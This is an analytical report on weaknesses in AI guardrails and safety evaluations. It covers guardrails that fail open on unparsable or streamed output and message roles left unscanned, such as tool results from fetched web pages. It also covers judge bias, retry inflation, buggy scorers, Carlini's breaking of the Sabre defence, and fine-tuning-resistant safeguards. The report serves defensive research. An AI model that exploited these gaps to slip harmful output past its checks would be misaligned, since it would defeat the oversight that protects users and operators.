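The two rules agree when the answer is exactly "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is empty, the first rule passes the text and the second flags it. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for Llama Guard uses the first rule.

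Before version 0.24.0, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit treated errors in parsing a content-safety answer as successful checks, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A "pass" was supposed to mean that a model had found the text acceptable, but it could also mean that the toolkit had failed to parse the model's answer. Version 0.24.0 reports these errors instead. The next release, 0.24.1, enabled the same checks to parse answers from Nemotron 3.5, which suggests that such errors can arise when an operator installs a newer model whose answer format the parser doesn't recognise.

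In version 0.24.0, NVIDIA also removed a feature that automatically converted true-or-false values and numbers into verdicts. Programmers' code now returns an explicit decision to allow, block or change a text. This makes it harder to confuse a "true" that means the text is safe with a "true" that means it is a violation.

LiteLLM accepts a score from Cygnal only if it is a number from 0 to 1 in a reply without an error mark. It rejects missing scores, text, true-or-false values and the special value "not a number". In most programming languages, comparing "not a number" with a threshold gives false, so simpler code would treat the score as below the threshold and pass the text. LiteLLM instead treats the reply as a failed check, but by default it logs the failure and still lets the request proceed.

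Zeph, an open-source program for running AI agents, has a guardrail with three possible verdicts: safe, flagged and error. In version 0.20.2, the code flags any answer from the guardrail model that doesn't begin with "SAFE" or "UNSAFE:", because a strange answer may mean someone has manipulated the model. According to a comment at the top of the same file, however, the handling of such answers depends on whether the operator has chosen to fail open or fail closed. The code is more cautious than the comment, since it flags these answers even when the operator has chosen to fail open.

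The cautious parser is case-sensitive, which could also cause errors. The file's documentation gives a small version of Llama Guard 3 as an example model, and Meta trained that model to answer in lower case. If it answered "safe" despite Zeph's instruction to write "SAFE", Zeph would flag every harmless message. An operator would notice that within minutes, but a fault that let harmful messages through could go unnoticed for months.

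In Zeph, the main function for deciding whether to block returns "no" for errors, including time-outs, and the developer has to call a second function to apply the operator's failure rule. The file explains this, but a developer who calls only the first function builds a guardrail that fails open even when it is set to fail closed.

### Replies that arrive before the verdict

Chat applications usually stream a reply, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. A guardrail that judges the complete reply would make the user wait until the model finishes. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that across 20 requests to GPT-4o, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without.

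NeMo Guardrails divides a streamed reply into chunks of 200 tokens and adds the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk as context. By default, the user receives each chunk before the check on it runs, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* for version 0.21.0. If the check finds a violation in the second chunk, the stream stops with an error message, but the user already has up to 400 tokens. Setting "stream_first" to false makes the user wait until each chunk has been checked. NVIDIA's timing test compared the default with no streaming, so it doesn't show how much of the speed gain this safer setting would keep.

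NVIDIA documents the default and warns about it, so this is another limit that users may overlook. The default also weakens a later fix, added in version 0.24.0, that makes checks on streamed output fail closed when they break. If the user receives text before the check, failing closed can stop only the rest of the reply.

OpenAI Guardrails waits for all checks by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming on, content that violates the policy "may briefly appear". The exposure is brief only if the application removes the text and nobody has already copied it or acted on it. Portkey, which passes requests to model providers, sends the whole reply first and then the guardrail's verdict in an extra message, but only if the developer has switched off a setting for strict compatibility with OpenAI's format. Otherwise, the guardrail still runs but Portkey doesn't send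 the verdict.

### Checks that never start

LlamaFirewall lets developers assign scanners to five message roles: user, system, tool, assistant and memory. If a role has no scanner, its messages go unscanned, even when every scanner works correctly. Meta's first example, which is meant as an introduction, assigns Prompt Guard to user messages only. When an agent fetches a web page, the text normally comes back as a tool message, so a developer who copied this example into a real agent would leave the page unscanned.

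Microsoft's filter has similar limits. According to the same 2024 page, it checks the latest user message in a chat for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on eight languages. The filter also runs on other languages, but Microsoft warns that quality may vary and tells customers to run their own tests. For a message in Polish, which is not one of the eight, a log entry would therefore show that the check was completed, but its accuracy would be unknown.

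Some guardrails are off by default. LiteLLM runs Vigil Guard only on requests that name it, unless the operator sets "default_on" to true. Without that setting, a request that omits the name gets an unscreened reply. Mend's library runs its checks on every call, but by default it reports violations without blocking them, according to Mend's *Enforcement*. OpenAI's library blocks them by default, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains. An operator who switched from OpenAI's library to Mend's and kept the defaults would still see violations in the results, but the texts would no longer be blocked.

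NVIDIA's records include three repaired cases in which NeMo Guardrails skipped a check or may not have acted on one:

| Version with the fix | Earlier behaviour | Behaviour after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18.0 | The toolkit accepted streaming requests when the operator had set up output checks but not enabled them for streaming | It raises an error |
| 0.18.0 | When several checks ran in parallel, the toolkit did not reliably set the signal to stop after a violation | It sets the signal |
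| 0.24.0 | A checking service silently returned a pass when the requested checks could not run on the messages supplied | It returns an error |

NVIDIA's *Releases* describes the first two faults, and the later release notes describe the third. In all three, a configured check didn't behave as an operator would expect. The parallel mode arrived in version 0.15.0, so the second fault may have existed for three releases. NVIDIA doesn't report whether that fault let any blocked text reach users. Version 0.18.0 also began validating the settings of content-safety checks when the program loads them, which catches some mistakes before the first user arrives.

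These cases are individual entries in documentation, changelogs and code. They don't give a failure rate for deployed systems, because operators can change most of the defaults and none of the developers reports how many installations a fault affected.

### Unreadable results in safety evaluations

Evaluation code needs a rule for handling judge answers it can't parse. In a test of 200 responses, a judge labels 20 harmful and 150 harmless, and the code can't parse its answers on the other 30. The attack success rate is 10% if the code counts those 30 as harmless, 25% if it counts them as harmful, and about 12% if it excludes them.

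| Treatment of the 30 responses | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 20 / 200 | 10% |
| Leave them out | 20 / 170 | 11.8% |
| Count them as harmful | 50 / 200 | 25% |

The first rule makes the model look safest, and a program can apply it by accident if it counts only answers that contain the word "harmful". Leaving the responses out gives the right rate only if they are harmful as often as the others, which isn't the case if, for example, the judge refuses to discuss the most dangerous responses. The true rate could then be anywhere up to 25 percent, even if every readable judgment is correct. Reading the 30 responses by hand would determine the rate. If 12 of them were harmful, it would be 16 percent.

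The choice of rule can change which model ranks as safer. If a second model gives 24 harmful responses out of 200 and all the judge's answers are readable, its rate is 12 percent. The first model looks safer under either of the first two rules, but it is less safe if more than four of its 30 unread responses are harmful.

Empty responses and failed calls are harder to interpret because they have several causes. In Microsoft's service, a blocked prompt produces an error, and a blocked reply usually comes back with no text and a marker showing that it was filtered. Code that counts every empty response as a refusal would record a refusal even when the model wrote something harmful and the filter removed it. That is acceptable in a test of the whole service but wrong in a test of the model. A call that fails because the researcher exceeded a usage limit is not evidence of how either one handles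 harmful prompts.

Errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. The judge in *UniSAFE* searches responses for refusal phrases. An empty response contains none, so the judge would treat it as compliance unless the code handles empty responses separately.

Tests of guardrails have the same problem, and they may treat unreadable outputs differently from the software in use. WildGuard's recall on the longest *LongGuard* texts is 0.1 percent when unreadable outputs count as wrong answers, but mozilla.ai's wrapper would block the texts that produce them. Unreadable outputs made up 40 percent of the total. If they were equally common on harmful and harmless texts, the same checkpoint in that wrapper would block about 40 percent of each.

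## Scoring model responses in safety evaluations

Even when the code can read every judge's answer, a published attack success rate depends on many other choices. For a test request that asks for a fake news story, researchers must decide whether the request belongs in the test, how the model picks its words, where the response stops, which judge reads it, what score counts as harmful, how many tries the attack gets and how to average the results. Papers usually name the test set and the judge, but the other choices are often visible only in the code, so most of the gaps here are omissions from the papers.

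### Which requests, and how many

Public test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues put their usual size at 100 to 500 harmful requests and cite evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159. Researchers often document poorly, or not at all, which requests they selected. Unless the repository lists those requests, nobody can repeat the test on the same material.

Rates from different subsets of HarmBench can be hard to compare even when papers document the subsets, because a summary table would label them all "HarmBench". Beyer and colleagues used the first 100 of its 400 requests in their template experiment, and the 300 that don't involve copyright in a larger experiment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checks judges against human labels, used a random 100.

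Small samples also make the rates imprecise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured rate is 50 percent, but Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95 percent interval from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. If the attack succeeds on 90 of 150 requests against a second model, the 10-point difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08), assuming the two results are independent. Halving the width of the interval would take about 600 requests, more than AdvBench (520), HarmBench (400) or StrongREJECT (313) contains.

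A larger sample doesn't help if the requests are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while complying with seven would be borderline and complying with two would be clearly acceptable. The earlier study had presented a success rate above 80 percent in this category as a sign that OpenAI's ban was failing.

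### Generating the response

Most researchers use greedy generation, while chat services usually sample words at random. A greedy test can therefore miss harmful answers that users would sometimes get. The setting may matter less than expected when each prompt is tried only once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 generation settings on Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful prompts, and the success rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures.

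The code also has to limit the length of the response. The usual source for the effect of this limit is the 2024 HarmBench paper by Mazeika and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues summarise it as finding that measured success rates fell as the tested model produced more tokens, and they suggest this is because judges make different errors at different lengths. Another possible reason is that a model can begin to comply and then back out, which Beyer and colleagues describe as recovering. A judge that reads only the opening would count that response as harmful.

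*SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks, defences and judges, warns that checking only the first words of a response can also miss harmful responses that begin with a disclaimer. The judge in *UniSAFE* searches only the first 20 characters, so it can make both errors.

*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a scorer for the toxicity test ToxiGen that used only the first token. The code compared the probabilities of two labels, toxic and non-toxic, but it only received the model's 50 most probable tokens. On most items neither label was among them, so the code assigned both a probability of zero and defaulted to the more common class. As a result, rewording the prompts appeared to have no effect at all on the model.

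Researchers have no standard length for the responses they score. Some fix the number of tokens the model generates, and others fix the number given to the judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the complete response because that is what users see. But complete responses can be long, and harmless text can cause a judge to miss harmful content, just as it can with a guardrail. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that HarmBench's judge missed 12 percent of harmful responses in their original form and 94 percent when a very long harmless passage followed them.

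### What counts as harmful

A judge applies some definition of harm even if the paper gives none. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful output. Five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

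In one example, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the response contains none. A classifier's verdict depends on whether its categories include misinformation. A person might decide the headline couldn't fool anyone.

To measure such differences, Wan and colleagues applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models under the GCG attack. The first author labelled every response by hand and found 48 harmful ones. The table shows rates for four of the evaluators, calculated from their errors.

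| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |

OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human rate because it had nearly equal numbers of misses and false alarms. Only 13 of its 58 flags were right, and it made the most errors of any evaluator in the table. A researcher who checked only whether the overall rate looked plausible would still have chosen it.

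The errors also differed between the two models. The success rates for Llama 2 and Llama 3 were 3.5 and 7.7 percent according to OpenAI Moderation, 4.4 and 1.9 percent according to the HarmBench classifier, and 4.2 and 5.0 percent according to the human labels. OpenAI Moderation flagged many Llama 3 refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, and the HarmBench classifier missed fake news and fake reviews. After correction for multiple tests, only OpenAI Moderation's difference between the models was statistically significant, although the human labels showed little difference.

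Wan and colleagues disclose two limits. One person labeled the data behind these figures, and they left the list of hazard categories out of Llama Guard 3's prompt, much as mozilla.ai's wrapper does for PolyGuard. The Llama Guard 3 row may therefore not represent the guardrail as Meta supplies it.

Some judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the code applies a cut-off to decide which responses count as successes. With one judge that scored from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5 gave 1.3 percent. With another judge that scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 percent at every cut-off tested because the scores clustered at the two ends. If a paper names the judge but omits the cut-off, the missing information can therefore affect the reported rate slightly or severalfold, depending on the judge.

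The judge's verdict can also depend on which version of the request the code gives it. Many attacks rewrite a harmful request as a role-play or a coding task. *SoK* reports that success rates from HarmBench's judge on the same saved responses differed by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether the judge received the original request or the rewritten one. Both versions are plausible inputs, and a programmer could pass the wrong one by choosing the wrong variable.

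### Empty successes and StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that researchers often exaggerated how effective their jailbreaks were and that existing evaluation methods scored jailbreaks much higher than human evaluators did. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. The model then gives a poor answer instead of refusing, and a search for refusal phrases counts that answer as a full success.

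Their StrongREJECT judge therefore measures how useful the answer is. A version of the test is available for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. According to Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, its documentation page, the code computes

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where refusal is 1 or 0 and the other two are ratings on five-point scales. A response that doesn't refuse and gets ratings of 4 and 3 scores 3.5 out of 5. If the ratings start at 1, as they usually do on such scales, a useless answer that doesn't refuse still scores 1.

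StrongREJECT also refers to other set-ups. Beyer and colleagues scored responses from 0 to 1 with a small model fine-tuned for the task, and counted any score above 0.5 as harmful. The Inspect version uses GPT-4o as the judge by default and reports an average score from 0 to 5. It also has 324 prompts, while Beyer and colleagues list 313. The extra 11 prompts could change an attack success rate by at most about 3 points. The different judge and scale matter more when comparing the two results.

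### Two judges on five million responses

Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models with the 300 HarmBench requests. They scored the same 5,269,564 responses with two common judges: HarmBench's classifier, which is built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge. StrongREJECT, which defines success more strictly, consistently gave lower success rates.

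The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 percent for specific attacks and 24 percent across models, apparently in percentage points. It differed even among four models all derived from Mistral 7B. A constant gap would leave rankings unchanged, but with this variation a defence could rank above a competitor under one judge and below it under the other on the same responses.

Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they can't say which judge was right. They also counted an attack as successful if any of its many responses passed the judge's test. This probably widens the gap, because each extra response gives the judges another chance to disagree. Agreement can be high on single responses. All eight evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested gave the same verdict on 928 of 1,040 responses, or 89 percent.

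When most responses are refusals, two judges can have high overall agreement but often disagree about which responses are harmful. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a defence called AdvSafe and checks its main judge, Llama Guard, against a judge based on a DeepSeek model. The two judges agreed on 361 of 400 responses, or 90 percent. But of the 62 responses that Llama Guard labelled unsafe, the second judge gave the same label to only 36.

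### Unfamiliar writing styles

Developers train judges on examples of harmful and harmless responses. In those examples, safety correlates with features of the writing, such as an apology at the start. A judge that relies on such features can do well on similar text but misjudge responses from a model that writes differently. Defences often change how a model writes, because retraining it to refuse or be careful also affects the tone, length and structure of its responses.

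Eiras and colleagues tested the effect of style directly by having a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, formal news and stories. A human annotator labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels in at least 99 percent of cases. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
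|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful responses, each miss adds 2 percentage points to a classifier's false-negative rate. The HarmBench classifier's 24-point rise means 12 more misses, and WildGuard's 10-point rise means only five. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harm in stories, but its false-positive rate rose from 12 to 18 percent.

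Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what such errors do to a measured rate. If α is the true attack success rate, TPR the judge's recall and FPR its false-positive rate, the expected result is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a defence leaves the true rate of harmful responses at 40 percent but makes the model write its responses as stories. The HarmBench classifier has a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.22 on the original responses, so the measured rate before the defence is 48 percent. On stories, its TPR is 0.64 and its FPR is 0.14, so the measured rate afterwards is 34 percent. The paper would report a 14-point improvement even though the true rate had not changed.

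The bias can also go the other way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case where two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy for each model wouldn't fix this. In one of their examples, two systems have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent because the judge makes more false negatives than false positives on the first system and the reverse on the second.

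Features as superficial as an apology can change which response a language model judges to be safer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models to choose the safer of two responses that differed only by an added apology. The right answer was a tie, but the apology shifted preferences by up to 98 percent. In a more realistic test comparing responses from two models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by up to 15 points. One judge penalised apologies instead of favouring them. Panels of judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

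*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges with 6,642 human labels across several attacks and four models, and reports that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The human labellers saw only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the data leave out the plain refusals that judges classify easily. The paper states that 78 percent of the labelled responses were harmful, but its counts, 1,437 of 6,642, give 22 percent. It corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that are harmful, so a reported rate of 60 percent would become 47 percent with the first figure and 13 percent with the second.

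Judge errors can also change a comparison between leading models. Beyer and colleagues re-examined an OpenAI paper that compared its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT. Reading the values off a figure, they estimated that an automated judge had rated 274 of o1's 313 responses safe and 247 of Claude's, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human labelers rated 92 percent of o1's responses and 90 percent of Claude's safe, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated Claude's share of safe responses by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5. OpenAI had published the human results in an appendix. Beyer and colleagues accept the OpenAI paper's overall conclusion because larger internal tests support it.

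For AdvSafe, the two judges disagreed mostly about the responses of the original, undefended model. Llama Guard rated the original model's response unsafe and the defended model's response safe for 252 requests. The second judge also rated 246 of those defended responses safe, but it matched both of Llama Guard's ratings for only 146 requests. For most of the other 106, it rated the original response safe as well. Checking only the defended model's responses would have missed these disagreements about the original model.

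### One try or many

The code also sets how many tries an attack gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1 percent chance per try becomes about 63 percent over 100 tries. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to a user who asks once and the second to an attacker who keeps trying.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a model never produced harmful output and the judge wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of its responses, 1,000 independent tries per request would give an attack success rate of 63 percent. Real judge errors cluster on certain requests, so the inflation would usually be smaller. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that false positives especially benefit one attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request.

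The way code averages results can hide how many times it tried each request. Suppose it tries each of 100 requests 10 times, and 60 of the 1,000 responses are harmful. The rate per response is 6 percent. The share of requests with at least one harmful response could be anywhere from 6 percent, if all the harmful responses come from six requests, to 60 percent, if each comes from a different request. A paper can report either the rate per response or the share of requests as the attack success rate.

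This also explains why temperature matters more with repeated tries. Suppose half of the requests succeed 40 percent of the time and the other half never do. The one-try average is 20 percent, and no number of tries can raise the share of requests that succeed at least once above 50 percent. If every request succeeds 20 percent of the time, the one-try average is the same, but nearly all of them succeed at least once in 49 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this shift, in which higher temperatures left the one-try average almost unchanged but gave more requests a small chance of success.

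### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second is that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity, and this validity depends on the requests and the judge.

A published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model illustrates a failure of coherence, because it measured the two success rates differently. It reported 89 percent for Generation Exploitation and 31 percent for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers produced 392 responses per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. For GCG, they judged a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1 percent chance of success per try gives a 98 percent chance of at least one success.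 The published rates may be accurate, but they don't show which attack is better.

The same problem affects claims that an attack beats plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88 percent with a similar number of tries, while plain prompts got one try each and reached 31 percent. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the remaining difference is uncertain, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from repetition.

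Readers can apply the first condition only if they know how the researchers computed the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were often ambiguous and that released code often omitted the calculation. Recomputing the rate later usually requires a log of every response and verdict.

Two rates that fail these conditions can still be useful separately. A single successful attack proves that a model can produce a certain kind of harmful output, whatever the rate.

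### Corrected scorers

Some corrections show how much a scoring fault mattered, most clearly in VLA-Arena, a benchmark and public leaderboard for models that control robots from images and instructions. Its safety measure adds cost points when, for example, an object falls, so a lower cost should mean a safer robot. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) tested the scorer with a robot that never moved. An older version of the scorer recorded 87 percent of the teapots, and all of the objects in another set of tasks, as fallen. The current version recorded no falls in 5,720 checks.

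The older code compared each object with the wrong starting position. In one set of tasks the stored rotation came from a discarded layout, and in the other the stored height was about 7 cm too high. The code also penalized falls only when the robot completed its task, so better robots received more false penalties. Jiang used both versions of the code to score the same set of recordings from two models.

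| Average safety cost | Older scorer | Current scorer |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| SmolVLA | 3.9 | 15.3 |

The correction reversed the order of the models. The older scorer recorded falls that hadn't happened, which contradicted the benchmark's description and explains the gap it showed between the models. Most of the gap under the new scorer comes from contact between the robot's gripper and obstacles, so the rewrite changed more than the faulty check. Jiang doesn't treat either order as a true safety ranking. The developers had labelled the rewrite a "non-breaking change", and 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries have numbers compatible with the older scorer.

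In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found similar faults in capability benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests agents on airline customer service, and its code graded only conversations that ended in a certain way and recorded the rest as failures. One agent often ended conversations differently, so about half of its runs were not graded. Grading all of them raised the agent's accuracy on 41 tasks from 30 to 43 percent and closed a 13-point gap to a rival. In a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, the same fault would make an agent look safer, because ungraded harmful runs would count as failures to cause harm.

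Corrections to scoring code can introduce new errors. Liu re-scored saved conversations from another benchmark, τ²-bench, using the benchmark's newer code. In four files, the code misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the test without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the output looked normal. Even a correct, announced fix to the same benchmark moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If a leaderboard mixes entries from before and after such a fix, its rankings reflect differences in scoring as well as differences between models.

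Other audits show what kinds of faults to expect. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports 219 flaws in agent benchmarks, most of which affect either a single task or every task. Within three rounds, repairs stopped all known ways of cheating on two benchmarks, but on benchmarks with flawed designs, a new search after the repairs found more ways to cheat. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs scored as failures and found that some had in fact succeeded. It didn't check runs scored as successes, so its results don't show whether wrongly passed runs offset the wrongly failed ones.

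Safety tests for agents have an extra problem, because the attack can make the task impossible. AgentDojo measures whether agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, and whether they still complete the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the malicious text has replaced the payment details. Even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay the bill, so the benchmark understates its usefulness.

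The effect of fixes to Inspect's evaluations is harder to judge. A February 2026 fix corrected how the StrongREJECT version selects a judge when the user hasn't named one. The changelog doesn't include scores from before or after the fix, so anyone with older results would have to check which judge produced them. In *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Generality Labs asks users who find a fault to upload logs showing it, which could make the effect of later fixes easier to measure.

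Logs can also reveal faults that never appear in a changelog. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts of agent tests for problems such as refusals and tool faults. If an agent fails a test of dangerous abilities because its tools broke, the result doesn't show that it lacks those abilities.

### Progress with imperfect measurements

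Beyer and colleagues present arguments against their own position. Image generators improved quickly even though researchers have long criticised the standard measures of image quality. Image classifiers that improved on one dataset have also tended to improve on others. Small test sets make research cheaper and faster, and 50 requests are enough to show a large effect. Judges have also improved as researchers have adopted stricter and more precise definitions of success.

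This is a good argument for research that looks for large effects. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators scored one attack 58 to 91 points above another, so a researcher using any of them would have chosen the same attack.

Automated scoring works less well for decisions that depend on the attack success rate itself. An image developer can see when a better score doesn't mean a better image, but harmful responses that a judge misses go unnoticed unless somebody reads them. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That would be enough to reveal a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time, but not to settle a difference of a few percentage points. If a laboratory had promised to withhold any model with an attack success rate above 5 percent, Llama 3 would have passed when scored with the HarmBench classifier (1.9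 percent) but failed with OpenAI Moderation (7.7 percent).

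## Defences whose reported strength depended on the evaluation code

Researchers test a defence by attacking it, so the evaluation code contains an attack as well as a judge. A faulty judge can bias the result in either direction, but a faulty attack usually makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attack can fail even when the defence is weak. This happened in 2024 with Sabre, a defence for image classifiers. It also happened, less clearly, with RepNoise and TAR, which aim to keep openly released language models safe when other people retrain them.

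### Gradients and gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, such as a handwritten 7 that people still read as a 7 but a classifier labels as a 0. Researchers usually limit how much each pixel may change. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the limit is 0.3, a black pixel can become no brighter than 0.3.

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which gives how much the classifier's score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Suppose an image of a digit has 784 pixels, and each unit of added brightness in a pixel raises or lowers the score for the correct digit by 0.01, depending on the pixel. An attack that uses the gradient can change every pixel by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of 784 × 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 2.35. If the attack picks directions at random, most of the changes cancel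 out, and the score typically moves by only √784 × 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08, which is 1/28 as much.

Gradient masking occurs when the attack receives a useless gradient even though the classifier is still easy to fool. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values to whole numbers, 0.20 and 0.21 both become 0, so the slope is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The usual remedy is a wrapper, code that gives the attack the slope of a similar, smoother function but leaves the rounding in place, so the classifier's output for any image stays the same.

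### Sabre

The 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper on Sabre, a defence against adversarial examples that processes each image before classification. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced Sabre's reported strength to a bug in the evaluation code. The code put a wrapper around the image processing, which is a standard way to get around gradient masking. But the processing already had a usable gradient, and the wrapper caused gradient masking by replacing that gradient with a poor substitute.

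Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0 percent. Sabre still classified any given image as before, but the attack now had the information it should have had from the start. The paper had reported accuracy under a strong attack, but the released code had run a weak one.

The paper contained warning signs that readers could have noticed without the code. Carlini's blog post for a wider audience, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), explains two of them. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the paper claimed more than 60 percent accuracy when an attack could change each pixel by 0.5. With that much freedom, an attack can turn every image into the same solid grey square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale. A classifier has to give the same answer to identical squares,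 so with ten digits no defence can be right more than about 10 percent of the time.

The paper also reported 83 percent accuracy without an attack and 94 percent under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a properly run attack can't raise accuracy. According to Carlini, Sabre's authors replied that the defence removes noise from images, which makes the classifier more accurate. Carlini answered that doing nothing would then be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. His answer is convincing because it holds even if they are right about the noise.

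Reviewers had missed a similar sign the year before. A defence paper at IEEE S&P 2023 reported that attacks succeeded only about 30 percent of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

### Fixes that changed the defence

When Carlini reported the fault, Sabre's authors said their first code release was incomplete and published another. The new release rounded pixel values, a step the paper had not described. This time the code lacked a wrapper where it needed one, so the rounding hid the gradient. Carlini added the wrapper, again by changing one line, and accuracy under attack fell below baseline levels.

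Carlini sent the authors this result about six weeks before publishing on 6 May 2024. They replied that the defence needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Carlini emailed them six times for details and also asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success. In late May, the authors supplied a third version with much larger changes, which the Sabre paper didn't describe either. When Carlini commented out one line during the attack, accuracy fell to 0 percent again.

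| Version of Sabre's code | Described in the paper? | Carlini's change | Accuracy under attack after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | Yes, as far as it went | Removed a wrapper | 0% |
| Second release | The new rounding component was missing | Added a wrapper | Below baseline |
| Third release, May 2024 | The further changes were missing | Switched off one line during the attack | 0% |

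By Carlini's account, the authors said they omitted details because these weren't fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replied that if the rounding was needed for security, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't needed, the defence was insecure without it. He accepts that code can have bugs, especially after researchers tidy it for publication. But problems in the released code can't explain the impossible MNIST figure, which was in the paper itself.

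The paper omits the added components. They also made the claim harder to check, because the name Sabre now referred to several different defences. Testing one release didn't establish how strong the next one was.

### RepNoise and TAR

A guardrail can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the guardrail. Developers can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove that behaviour. RepNoise and TAR are two 2024 attempts to make such protection withstand fine-tuning.

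Rosati and colleagues designed RepNoise to make a model's internal representations of harmful text look like random noise. Training minimises

loss = L_ordinary − α × L_harmful + β × L_noise

where L_ordinary and L_harmful are the model's prediction errors on ordinary and harmful text, L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from noise, and α and β are weights. The model therefore learns to predict ordinary text well and harmful text badly. Rosati and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, it still refused more than 90 percent of harmful test questions.

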